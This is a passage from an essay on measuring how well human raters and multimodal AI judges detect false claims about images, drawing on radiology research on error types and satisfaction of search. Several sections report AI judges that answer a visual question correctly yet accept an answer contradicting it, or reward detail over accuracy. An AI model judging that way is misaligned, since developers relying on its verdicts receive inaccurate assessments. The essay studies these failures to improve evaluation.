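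LROC marking is probably the easiest to add to an existing rating task because it needs only one more click. A rater who guesses will pick the false claim in the kitchen answer one time in eight, and more often in a shorter answer, so the investigator should report the chance of guessing correctly. Swensson (2005), in *Measuring detection and localization performance*, assumes that a reader's rating and first choice of location both depend on the most suspicious finding. This seems reasonable for radiologists, but a model judge might give a low score because of an answer's style and name the kettle only when it has to explain the score.

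Using claims simplifies the acceptance region, but some decisions remain. "A striped towel hangs from the oven door" could be wrong about the pattern, the object or the place. If there is no table, the claim that a bowl of lemons stands on it is also false, and someone has to decide whether to count one error or two. A rater might also mark the kettle because she mistakenly thinks it is green. Asking her for a correction would reveal this mistake, but asking her to draw a box around the kettle in the photograph would not.

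### Does marking make raters more consistent?

The best evidence comes from a related task, judging AI-generated images. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova et al., 2026) compared ways of doing this. Its six annotators, who all had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, judged images that three generators had made from 30 prompts.

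When the annotators rated visual defects from 1 to 5, their agreement was poor. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.39 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.50). When they painted over the defects with a digital brush instead, alpha was 0.82 (0.56 to 0.89).

The brush figure doesn't measure agreement about location, even though the gain from marking looks large. Eldesokey and colleagues reduced each set of brush marks to the share of the image's pixels it covered. If one annotator painted a deformed hand and another painted a patch of sky of the same size, they would count as agreeing perfectly. Large disagreements also fell from 62% of images to none, but a disagreement counted as large only if the gap was at least 40% of the scale. For the brush, this presumably means 40% of the image, and two people marking small defects would rarely differ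 by that much.

The results for text inside images are more convincing. For another 30 prompts, the annotators judged whether the generated picture contained the right words:

| Method | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for the whole text | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.75 |
| Rating for the whole text | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| Word-by-word marks, combined into one score | 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
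| Word-by-word marks, compared individually | 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.97 |

The last row measures agreement about where the errors are. The intervals for the overall rating and the combined word score overlap, so the advantage of marking words over using a good rating scale may be small. Annotators could also click the gap between any two adjacent words to report extra text. A study of written answers would need something similar for omissions, since a rater can't mark a claim that isn't in the answer.

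Higher agreement doesn't prove higher accuracy. If all six annotators overlooked a sixth finger, they would agree and be wrong. Six people who misread the kitchen clock as Tom did would likewise agree on the wrong claim. To find out whether marking makes raters more accurate, someone would have to plant known errors and count how many of them raters catch using each method.

Some disagreements were unrelated to the marking method. When asked whether a picture showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named thing, annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time. With three reference photographs beside the picture, this fell to 2.5%. Agreement (alpha) rose only from 0.47 to 0.57, or to 0.64 when annotators could also give a graded answer.

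### Why a rater misses an error

Tom's marks show that he missed the kettle, but not whether he ever looked at it. Kundel and colleagues studied this question in radiology by recording people's eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They divided the misses into three kinds, which *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* calls search, recognition and decision errors. In a search error, the reader never looks at the nodule. In a recognition error, she looks at it briefly without registering anything of interest. In a decision error, she looks long enough to notice it but decides it doesn't need reporting.

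*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the cutoffs from an early study by Kundel and Nodine. They counted a reader as having looked at a nodule if the reader's gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it. If the look lasted less than 600 milliseconds, they called the miss a recognition error, and otherwise a decision error. About 30% of the errors were failures of search, 25% of recognition and 45% of decision, so in more than two thirds of them the reader had looked in the right place.

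The split depends on the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors made up a relatively small share of misses in a study of CT lung screening, and search errors were almost absent in a study of virtual colonoscopy. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* also notes that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single time cutoff may put some misses in the wrong group.

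An investigator could track annotators' eyes in the same way, but it would be cheaper to return to each missed error afterwards and ask about it directly. If Tom says that the kettle is blue when someone points to it, he could see the colour well enough. A model has no gaze to record, but it can answer the same question. The nearest equivalents for a model judge, which are only approximate, might look like this:

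| Miss | Annotator | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never looks at the hob | Gives the same verdict with a different photograph |
| Recognition | Glances at the kettle without taking in its colour | Gives the wrong colour when asked directly |
| Decision | Notices that the kettle is blue but lets the claim pass | Gives the right colour when asked, but accepts the answer |

The rating format affects which misses are possible. An annotator who must judge each of the eight claims will probably look at the kettle, because claim 6 refers to it. This should reduce search errors, but a study that uses this format can't measure how often annotators miss things when they judge whole answers.

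### Judges that do almost as well without the image

The simplest test of whether a model judge uses the image is to remove the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested six models this way, having each choose between two answers. Without the image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. The largest loss for any model was 4 points, and two models scored very slightly higher without the image on one of the benchmarks.

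The small losses in accuracy when the image is removed show that a judge can get most of its score on these benchmarks from the text. Those losses alone don't establish that the judges are nearly blind to images, as Zou and colleagues describe them, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If removing the image changed 200 verdicts out of 1,000, with 105 going from right to wrong and 95 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by only 1 point even though the image affected a fifth of the verdicts.

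Zou and colleagues suggest that the judges mainly reward informativeness, meaning how much fact, explanation or context an answer adds to a minimal reply. They asked GPT-4o to pick the more informative answer in each pair without giving it the image, then compared the judges' accuracy on pairs where people had preferred that answer with their accuracy on the rest.

On the first benchmark, GPT-4o as a judge was right 85% of the time when people had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% of the time when they hadn't. Its overall accuracy looked respectable because only 32% of the pairs were of the harder kind. With an even split, it would have scored about 56%. A preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 45 points when the two answers were about the same length.

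Mistakes in the human labels could explain part of this gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the more informative answer is better in 80% of pairs and that 10% of the labels are wrong. Many of the pairs in which the less informative answer is labelled better would then be mislabelled, and a perfect judge would agree with the label on only 69% of them, against 97% of the others. But Zou and colleagues corrected some labels by hand, and 26% is far below 69%, so label errors can't be the main explanation.

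The judges sometimes let through errors that they could detect. In one example, the task is to name a park from a photograph that doesn't show its name. One answer points this out, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The model correctly replies that the name can't be determined when asked the question directly, but prefers the invented name when asked to judge the two answers. This closely resembles a radiologist's decision error. Zou and colleagues support the point with examples, so it is hard to say what share of a judge's mistakes are of this kind.

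Judges may reward detail partly because their instructions ask for it. Common judging prompts list helpfulness, depth and level of detail alongside accuracy. A developer who mainly cares about false claims could first try removing the criteria other than accuracy.

Zou and colleagues instead changed the judging procedure. In their method, BIRCH, the judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into a single reference, then compares the original answers with that reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66% to 76% overall and from 26% to 45% on the harder pairs. These gains are substantial for roughly twice the computing time, but accuracy on the harder pairs is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Using the judge's own direct answer as the reference worked less well, because the judge then rejected true details that its answer had left out.

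### Changing the image instead of removing it

A more precise test changes only the fact in dispute. The judge sees the kitchen photograph with the "red kettle" answer and rejects the answer. Someone then edits the photograph to make the kettle red and shows it to the judge with the same answer. A judge that relies on the image should now accept the answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, turn this into the Verdict Grounding Score (VGS):

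VGS = (share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change after a harmless control)

The control re-encodes the image file without changing its content, to account for judges whose verdicts are unstable. A judge that ignores the image scores 0. A judge that is always right or always wrong scores 1, because the score measures only whether the image affects the verdict.

Khanbayov and Kurban's main point is that a score near 0 doesn't show that a judge ignores images. The judge may have read the original photograph correctly but missed the edit, which would leave its verdict unchanged, just as ignoring the image would.

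They therefore add a second test, the detection probe, which uses only the original photograph. The judge scores a correct text and a copy with one false visual claim, such as "red kettle" where the correct text says "blue kettle". The detection rate is how often the correct text gets the higher score. If the two texts are equally plausible without the photograph, a judge that ignores the photograph can't exceed 50%, and ties will lower its rate further.

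Under certain assumptions, the two tests together show how often the judge misses the edit. The correct text wins exactly when the judge reads the original image correctly, so the detection rate equals its reading accuracy there. The verdict on the false text changes exactly when the judge reads the edited image correctly, so the share of changed verdicts equals its reading accuracy after the edit. The difference between the two accuracies is:

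missed edits = detection rate − VGS − (share of verdicts that change after the control)

Suppose a judge reads 80% of the original images and 50% of the edited ones correctly, and changes 4% of its verdicts after the control. Its VGS is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46, and the formula gives 0.80 − 0.46 − 0.04 = 0.30 for missed edits. Someone who saw only the VGS would underestimate how well the judge reads the original images.

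Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four sets of questions, mostly about charts, diagrams and visual illusions. The figures are averages over the four sets:

| Judge | VGS | Detection rate | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
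| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

These averages are rough because the smallest set, with 16 items, counts as much as the largest, with 104. But the VGS was no higher than the detection rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and question set, and it was lower in all 18 combinations from the two larger sets.

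Llama-3.2-Vision had a VGS of 0 on 22 questions about maps, but it preferred the correct text every time. Some judges reached 64% on these questions without any image, so the two texts may not have been equally plausible. Even at that rate, a judge would get all 22 right by chance only about once in 18,000 tries, so Llama-3.2-Vision was almost certainly using the maps.

Khanbayov and Kurban count six such false alarms, where the VGS was below 0.20 and the detection rate was above 50%. However, a detection rate just over 50% is weak evidence, because a judge that ignores the image could reach about 55% by luck on 100 items, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for individual detection rates.

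### How far to trust the missed-edit figures

The formula assumes that the verdict depends on the image only through one attribute, such as the kettle's colour. It also assumes that the true and false texts are equally plausible without the image, that the judge treats them the same way, and that a misreading of the original never happens to match the false claim. This last assumption fails when the attribute has only two possible values, because any misreading then matches the false claim. Two of the four question sets have this problem, including one of the two larger ones. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that on the larger sets the typical judge acts on only about half of the edits it could otherwise read, but this estimate depends partly on data that violate the assumption.

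They also asked some of the judges directly what the images showed, and found two problems with the judges' scoring. On one of the small sets, three of four judges scored a text ending in "yes" far above an equally correct text ending in "no". On the map questions, some judges' scores moved after the edit without crossing the cutoff between rejecting and accepting. A low VGS can therefore reflect where a judge's cutoff lies as well as how it reads the image. The detection probe avoids this because it compares two scores and needs no cutoff.

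It isn't clear why judges miss so many edits. Khanbayov and Kurban varied the size of the change to bars in charts, and for three of four judges, larger changes did not alter more verdicts, as they should if the judges missed edits because they were too small to notice.

The choice of control matters in simpler tests too. The four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it came from a different question. Four open-weight judges showed the reverse, changing 24% for a blank image and 41% for a wrong one. A judge that reacts more to a missing image than to a wrong one may be detecting that an image is present while making little use of what it shows. Swapping in a different image is therefore a better test of image use than blanking it.

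Neither the VGS nor the detection rate predicted how well a judge would choose among several candidate answers. On chart questions, VisualPRM-8B picked a visually wrong candidate 42% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude-Sonnet-4.5, although VisualPRM-8B scored much higher on both measures. The comparison included only eight judges, so it could have missed a weak relationship. Still, a developer who needs a judge to choose among answers should test the judge on that task.

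Most of these models are old. Khanbayov and Kurban describe eight of their nine as a generation behind the frontier, and the judges that Zou and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. The ninth, Gemini-3.5-Flash, was audited in August 2026 and had the highest VGS and detection rate of the nine, so newer judges may well do better on both tests. But newer models don't always do better. Khanbayov and Kurban also tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, after recording their prediction that its VGS would be below its detection rate. The prediction held on all four sets, but on the chart questions its VGS was only 0.04 and its detection rate only 0.21. A detection rate that low provides no evidence that the model was using the charts.

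### Training a judge to check the image

Developers can also train judges to rely more on images. In *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), the judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each answer, checks each claim against its description, and finally gives scores. For the kitchen answer, it would have to write down the kettle's colour before reading claim 6 closely.

Without any training, this order raised a model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image-editing comparisons and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test used 500 pairs, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues then trained the model with rewards for correct verdicts and for reversing its preference when the two answers swapped places. The trained judge scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, higher than the much larger Gemini 3 Pro.

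The swap reward mainly corrects a preference for whichever answer comes first. Before training with it, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second. Kumar and colleagues argue that the reward also encourages image use, based on a test that gave the untrained model real, swapped and blank images. Its verdicts were most consistent when it saw the real images and least consistent when it saw the swapped ones, because it described the wrong scene and then found that the claims didn't match. They acknowledge that a model could still learn to write a consistent account that has little to do with the image.

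Khanbayov and Kurban describe a more direct approach by Park and colleagues, who train a judge on responses altered to contradict the image. This is similar to the detection probe, with the advantage that it uses unedited photographs. Running the probe on new items before and after either kind of training would show whether the judge had improved at noticing visual details, such as a blue kettle, or only at the benchmark.

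## Whether finding one error hides another

The kitchen answer contains one false claim, but a long AI-written description can easily contain several. Suppose the kitchen answer had a ninth claim, that a large dog is asleep on the floor, and the photograph shows no dog. Almost any rater would catch that error. Would catching it make her more likely to miss the error about the red kettle?

Radiologists call the corresponding problem satisfaction of search. A reader misses one abnormality, or fails to report it, because another one is present.

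In a rating task, the effect would do little harm if the developer only needs an overall verdict, since the rater should reject an answer that invents a dog whether or not they also notice the error about the kettle. It would do more harm if the developer trains a model on verdicts about individual claims, because the false claim that the kettle is red would be labeled true in the training data. It could also spoil comparisons between two answers that both invent the dog when only one gets the kettle wrong, because the rater may miss the error that should decide between them.

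Nobody appears to have tested raters of AI answers for satisfaction of search, but radiologists have been running experiments on it since 1990.

### Telling it apart from similar failures

Satisfaction of search differs from inattentional blindness, in which someone absorbed in a task fails to report something the task didn't call for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which radiologists searched a chest CT scan for lung nodules. The investigators had inserted an image of a gorilla the size of a matchbook, and 83% of the radiologists did not report it, although many had looked straight at it. In satisfaction of search, the reader is supposed to report every abnormality, but the presence of one makes the reader more likely to miss another.

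A radiologist told to report only nodules may see a broken rib and leave it out, so an unreported abnormality was not necessarily overlooked. Fatigue is a different explanation, because a tired reader can miss things in any image, whether or not it contains a second abnormality.

To isolate satisfaction of search, an investigator has to keep the reader, the instructions and the rest of the image the same, and change only whether the other abnormality is there.

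### The Iowa design

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, worked out a way to do this at the University of Iowa. Most later radiology experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. Collect a set of chest radiographs. Typically half show a real abnormality, such as a broken rib, and half show none. The real abnormalities are called "native".
2. Copy each radiograph and add a simulated lung nodule to the copy, away from any native abnormality. Nothing else differs.
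3. Have every reader read both versions, reporting any abnormality along with a confidence rating.
4. Discard all responses to the nodule.
5. Draw one ROC curve for the native abnormalities without the nodule and another with it, and compare them.

Without the fourth step, a reader who spots an obvious nodule but misses an abnormal rib would be scored as correct, because she called the image abnormal. Native abnormalities are equally common with and without the nodule, so she can't use the nodule to predict whether the image contains another abnormality.

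### What happened when radiologists were tested

In the 1990 experiment, adding nodules made readers less accurate on the native abnormalities. The average area under the individual readers' ROC curves fell significantly (p = 0.025). The evidence was weaker when Berbaum and colleagues pooled the ratings into a single curve (p = 0.080).

In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers to test whether they stop looking once they have found something, as the name "satisfaction of search" implies. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, the readers found the nodule after 18 seconds and the native abnormality after 25. They spent as long on images with two lesions as on images with one or none, but the loss of accuracy appeared again.

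Readers might still have spent too little time looking at the abnormality they missed. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, tracked the gaze of 20 radiologists over ten radiographs, each shown with and without a nodule. When readers missed the native abnormality with a nodule present, they had looked at it for 9.4 seconds on average, about as long as the 9.5 seconds they spent on it before reporting it when there was no nodule. So shorter viewing didn't explain the misses. However, only one of the ten radiographs lacked a native abnormality, which left almost no way to measure false alarms. Readers may therefore have recognised fewer abnormalities when a nodule was present, or just become more reluctant to report them.

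In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) tried to separate failures of recognition from faulty decisions. Twenty readers described what they were looking at as they read 58 radiographs, and separately listed what they would report. This time the nodules did not reduce the ROC area for reports about other abnormalities. A smaller effect remained among abnormalities that a reader caught in one version and missed in the other, and the commentaries suggested that most of those misses were failures of recognition. Berbaum and colleagues suspect that talking made the readers more systematic, which would have weakened the effect. Asking annotators to explain their verdicts might weaken it in the same way.

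Pointing out a nodule to readers may not help them find other abnormalities. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, simulated a computer program that always marked the added nodule and never marked anything else. Sixteen readers used it on 57 radiographs. They reported more nodules than readers in an earlier experiment (49 against 43), but their average ROC area for native abnormalities still fell from 0.68 to 0.65 when a nodule was present, a drop that was significant only on a one-tailed test. Even so, a developer who automatically flags the obvious errors in an answer shouldn't assume that this will help human raters find the subtle ones.

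The pattern was different in chest CT. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2013) had 18 radiology residents and fellows read 70 examinations with and without added nodules. Another 14 then read a revised set in which the native abnormalities, those already in the scans, were more noticeable. In both experiments, readers missed more native abnormalities when nodules were added, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and the ROC area didn't change. They had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting abnormalities, and they also spent less time on slices without abnormalities.

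Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, reversed the roles, with subtle nodules as the target and other abnormalities as the distraction. Their 15 readers showed no effect of distraction over 51 examinations. But these readers were poor at finding the nodules even without a distraction, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A simulated program that pointed out the nodules improved their accuracy on nodules considerably without making them worse at finding the other abnormalities.

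In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) returned to chest radiographs, this time with 20 radiologists reading 64 digital images instead of film. The nodules made no difference to accuracy (p = 0.93), but they made readers more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001). Viewing time stayed the same. When the team reanalysed its early film studies with newer methods, it found the same reluctance and also a loss of accuracy. It isn't clear why the loss disappeared, but Berbaum and colleagues suggest that radiologists' training and working habits may have changed.

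Hits fell in both 1990 and 2015. An investigator who counted only hits would have seen the same effect both times, but the ROC analysis shows that the cause had changed.

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, repeated the experiment with 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. The added nodules lowered the average hit rate over a range of cutoffs from 0.39 to 0.33, and the average false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.05. Under the equal-variance formulas, the criterion rises from 0.78 to 1.04 and d′ from about 1.0 to 1.2. This check is rough because each rate is an average, but it gives no sign that the readers' discrimination got worse. Krupinski and colleagues conclude that fatigue adds to satisfaction of search without changing its nature. Fatigue lowers hits more than false alarms, whereas an added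 nodule lowers both.

### Why one target might hide another

*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues, covers the rival explanations for the effect. It isn't limited to radiologists. Undergraduates searching for the letter T among L-like shapes also miss a second T after finding a first. Cognitive scientists started calling these errors "subsequent search misses" in 2013 because there was no conclusive evidence that satisfaction caused them.

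The original satisfaction theory is that people stop searching too early after finding one target. The 1991 timings are evidence against this, but people who search for less time after a first find miss more second targets. People also search longer if they expect another target.

According to a second theory, perceptual set, finding one target prepares people to look for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage check with almost a hundred types of target, searchers missed fewer second items when the two were alike. They still missed some when the items were identical, so perceptual set can't explain every miss. If the theory holds for raters, a rater who finds an invented dog might look for other invented objects and pay less attention to colours.

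The first target may also take up attention and working memory. People do better on the second target when the first disappears from the display once found, and worse when clutter surrounds the second. Adamo and colleagues combine these ideas in an "attentional template" theory. In this theory, the first target found becomes the searcher's mental picture of what to look for, which helps with similar targets but leaves less capacity for others until the picture fades. They describe the theory as largely untested.

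The review also shows that the estimated effect can depend on which trials the analysts count. In one set of laboratory data, the effect was 0.93 standard deviations when they counted every trial in which the searcher found the obvious target, but 1.63 when they counted only those in which the searcher found it first. The second method excludes trials in which the subtle target was easy enough to find first, so the remaining trials are harder than average. The Iowa design avoids this problem by scoring every case, regardless of the order in which the reader found things.

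### Two studies of models that come close

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to count the Ts in displays containing one to four black Ts among black Ls. Claude gave the exact number for 96.7% of the 300 displays and GPT-5.5 for 99.3%. Neither showed a significant tendency to count too few or too many, whereas they should have undercounted if finding one T made them miss others. Both used more reasoning tokens as the displays got fuller.

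This is evidence against a large effect in these two models on a simple task. But Claude gave only about ten wrong counts and GPT-5.5 gave two, so a small effect would have been very hard to detect. All the targets were identical, which is when perceptual set predicts the fewest misses. The question also told the models that there might be several targets. And a total doesn't show which targets a model found, since the model can miss one T, count an L by mistake and still get the right number.

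A model can also report the wrong total after finding every item. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to list and count the shapes in much denser scenes. In one scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 correctly but gave counts that added up to 188. Claude Sonnet 5.5 listed every shape correctly in 39 of 50 scenes but gave wrong counts in all 39. Researchers studying model judges should therefore ask for a list of errors and count the errors themselves.

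Other models do stop searching too early. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models hard search tasks with a zoom tool. Giving up or answering prematurely accounted for 75% of one model's failures and 85% of the other's. These models stopped after an unsuccessful search, whereas the satisfaction theory is about stopping after finding something.

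Shin's own experiments tested how narrow instructions affect what models report. He wrote 64 text-only radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest). When asked to report everything significant, the four models he tested mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned it.

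Shin found something similar with images when he added a yellow star or a faint disc to pictures of chests and asked the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, although it usually did when asked to describe everything. Among stronger models tested on 24 of the written scenarios, GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding in every valid answer to the narrower requests, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it at least 83% of the time.

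One objection is that these models were only following instructions. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following a task instruction, so following instructions is how the blindness arises. That is a reasonable defence of the work-up result, but it is less convincing for "report only the nodule", where the user asked the model to leave out the other finding.

Either way, the experiment doesn't test satisfaction of search, because Shin changed the instruction and left the nodule in place throughout. A test would keep the instruction to report everything and remove the nodule. Under the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time despite the nodule, which hints that the nodule didn't hide it. But the scenarios stated that finding in words, so the models didn't have to search for it.

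If a developer's rubric covers only whether the answer identifies the main object correctly, the judge may assess only that and not mention other errors, such as the one about the dog.

### Judges and reviewers who face several errors

Most tests of multimodal judges are designed to avoid the question of whether finding one error hides another. Khanbayov and Kurban insert exactly one false visual step into each reasoning trace, and *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) inserts only one type of reasoning error per response. This makes it clear what the judge missed, but it can't show how errors interact.

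Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, come closest to testing whether finding one error hides another. They made two damaged copies of each correct answer, one with a visual error and one with a visual error plus faulty reasoning. Existing judges preferred the correct answer to the copy with both flaws more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy was more than 10% lower when the copy had only the visual error.

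So a second error made the bad answer easier to reject, but that doesn't rule out satisfaction of search. A judge can reject the copy with both errors for its reasoning alone, without noticing the visual error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater catches the dog error 95% of the time and the kettle error 50% of the time, independently. She rejects an answer with both errors 97.5% of the time. If catching the dog error lowers her chance of catching the kettle error to 20%, she still rejects the answer 97.5% of the time. Catching the dog error is enough for her to reject it, so an overall verdict can't show the effect, however large it is.

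Park and colleagues also asked the judges directly about the disputed visual detail. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misranked 30.5% of the pairs with a purely visual error, but in just over half of those cases it answered the direct question correctly. Zou and colleagues had described this kind of mistake mainly through examples. Park and colleagues' figure suggests that it is common, at least in a small model.

*Why Stop at One Error?* (2025) reports that models are much worse at debugging code that contains several bugs. But the benchmark counts a response as correct only if it identifies every bug, so scores would fall even if finding one bug did not hide another. A model that finds each bug 80% of the time, independently of the others, would find all the bugs in a four-bug program only 41% of the time.

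*First Come First Served* (2022) gave human reviewers code with two planted defects and varied which came first. Of the 56 people who saw the "corner case" defect first, 34 found it and 24 found the other defect. With the order reversed, more people found the other defect. In the group that saw the corner case first, those who found it were about as likely to find the second defect (15 of 34, or 44%) as those who missed it (9 of 22, or 41%). But careful reviewers tend to find both defects, which could hide some interference, and no group saw the code with only one defect for comparison.

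Seeing someone else's findings can even help. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises an experiment with 85 reviewers in which existing comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

### An added-error test for raters

The Iowa design could be adapted to AI answers without much difficulty. For each photograph, the investigator would write four versions of the answer, which differ in two claims:

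| | Ninth claim true: "The floor is tiled" | Ninth claim false: "A large dog is asleep on the floor" |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle claim true: "blue" | No errors | Obvious error only |
| Kettle claim false: "red" | Subtle error only | Both errors |

The true ninth claim keeps the answers about the same length. Raters mark every claim they think is false and rate how suspicious they are of it. The analyst uses only the ratings for the kettle claim, counting an unmarked claim as the lowest rating. Comparing the ratings for "red" and "blue" over many photographs, each with its own subtle error, gives one AUC for answers without the dog and another for answers with it.

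Several details could spoil the comparison:

- **Stopping must not be sensible.** If raters only have to accept or reject the answer, there is no reason to read on after the dog. The instructions should ask for every error.
- **The errors should concern different parts of the photograph.** A dog lying beside the hob would draw attention to the kettle.
- **The obvious error should come first in half of the answers.** The code-review results suggest that position alone affects what people find.
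- **Nobody should tell the raters how many errors to expect.** In an example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one error in a passage when it had no number to go on, and exactly six when the prompt said six.
- **The prompt has to stay the same.** In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model judge's detection of omitted reasoning steps ranged from 31% to 90% depending on how the prompt described the task.
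- **The subtle errors need to be moderately hard.** Schartz and colleagues' readers found too few nodules for a distraction to matter much, and Wick's models found nearly every T.

Human raters would remember the kitchen, so each should see only one version of it, with the versions rotated among raters. A model judge can rate all four versions in separate conversations.

The same materials would work in two other formats. In a **pairwise** version, the rater chooses between the red-kettle answer and the blue-kettle answer, and either both contain the dog or neither does. Since the dog never distinguishes the two answers, any difference in accuracy between pairs with the dog and pairs without it comes from the dog's effect on the kettle judgment. If only one answer contained the dog, the rater could choose correctly without looking at the kettle.

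In a **claim-by-claim** version, the rater gives a verdict on each of the nine claims in turn, which should prevent early stopping. If the interface shows one claim at a time and doesn't allow changes, a dog claim that comes after the kettle claim can't affect the kettle verdict, which provides a useful check. For a model, the investigator can also put each claim in a separate conversation, so that the model never sees the dog claim while judging the kettle claim. This gives a baseline without interference.

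### What each result would mean

These invented figures show why the test needs false alarms as well as hits. All of them refer to the kettle claim:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the dog | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| With the dog, if discrimination falls | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| With the dog, if the criterion gets stricter | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.86 |

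In both cases, the dog reduces the share of red kettles that raters catch from 60% to 50%.

A drop in AUC would mean raters become worse at telling a wrong colour from a right one when the dog is there, as the film-era radiologists apparently did with abnormalities. The other formats could help find the cause. If the drop disappears when raters have to judge every claim, they were probably stopping early or skimming. If it remains, they are checking the kettle claim and still getting it wrong more often.

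**A shift in criterion** with no change in AUC would resemble the 2015 result. Raters might, for example, feel that a complaint about the kettle is petty after one about the dog. Pairwise comparisons can help check for this. A general reluctance to object applies to both answers and largely cancels out, so pairwise accuracy should hardly change. A developer could respond by using a lower cutoff for claims in answers that already contain an obvious error, or by telling raters that small errors still count.

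**No change** in how often raters catch the subtle errors would be good news for anyone who trains on claim-level labels, but only if raters caught a moderate share of those errors and the confidence interval rules out a loss large enough to matter. The result would also apply only to the kinds of error tested. For example, an error about a dog might not distract raters from a kettle's wrong colour but might distract them from an invented cat.

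The criterion could also move the other way. A nodule is weak evidence about whether a patient has a broken rib, but describing a dog that isn't in the image suggests that the model is unreliable. Raters who have learned that AI errors cluster might check the remaining claims more carefully, or object to them on thinner evidence. More careful checking would raise the AUC, while objecting on thinner evidence would catch more errors but also flag more correct claims.

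If raters do miss subtle errors after obvious ones, the laboratory work on disappearing targets suggests a remedy. Once a rater has flagged the dog claim, the developer could delete it and show the shortened answer to the same rater or a new one. There is already some evidence that a second pass helps model judges. Shin had another model check narrow reports on 24 scenarios for omissions, and it recovered every dangerous finding the first model had left out. It also raised a false alert on 3 of 24 scenarios with no such finding, so the extra pass would cost more and produce some unnecessary objections.

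## How much readers differ, and who decides what is true

To say that a rater missed an error, someone has to know what the image shows. Anyone can check a photograph to see that a kettle described as red is blue. It is harder to know whether a shadow on a chest film is disease, and radiologists learned in the mid-twentieth century that one radiologist's opinion wasn't enough to decide.

### How far radiologists disagree

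L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist, began publishing studies of diagnostic error in 1949. He found that experienced radiologists missed 30% of the chest films that showed disease, reported disease on 2% of those that didn't, and contradicted their own earlier readings 20% of the time. A professor of radiology hoped Garland would drop the subject because the results were bad for morale.

The 30% error rate is a share of the diseased films only. Garland pointed out that the rate is much smaller when calculated over every film in the set.

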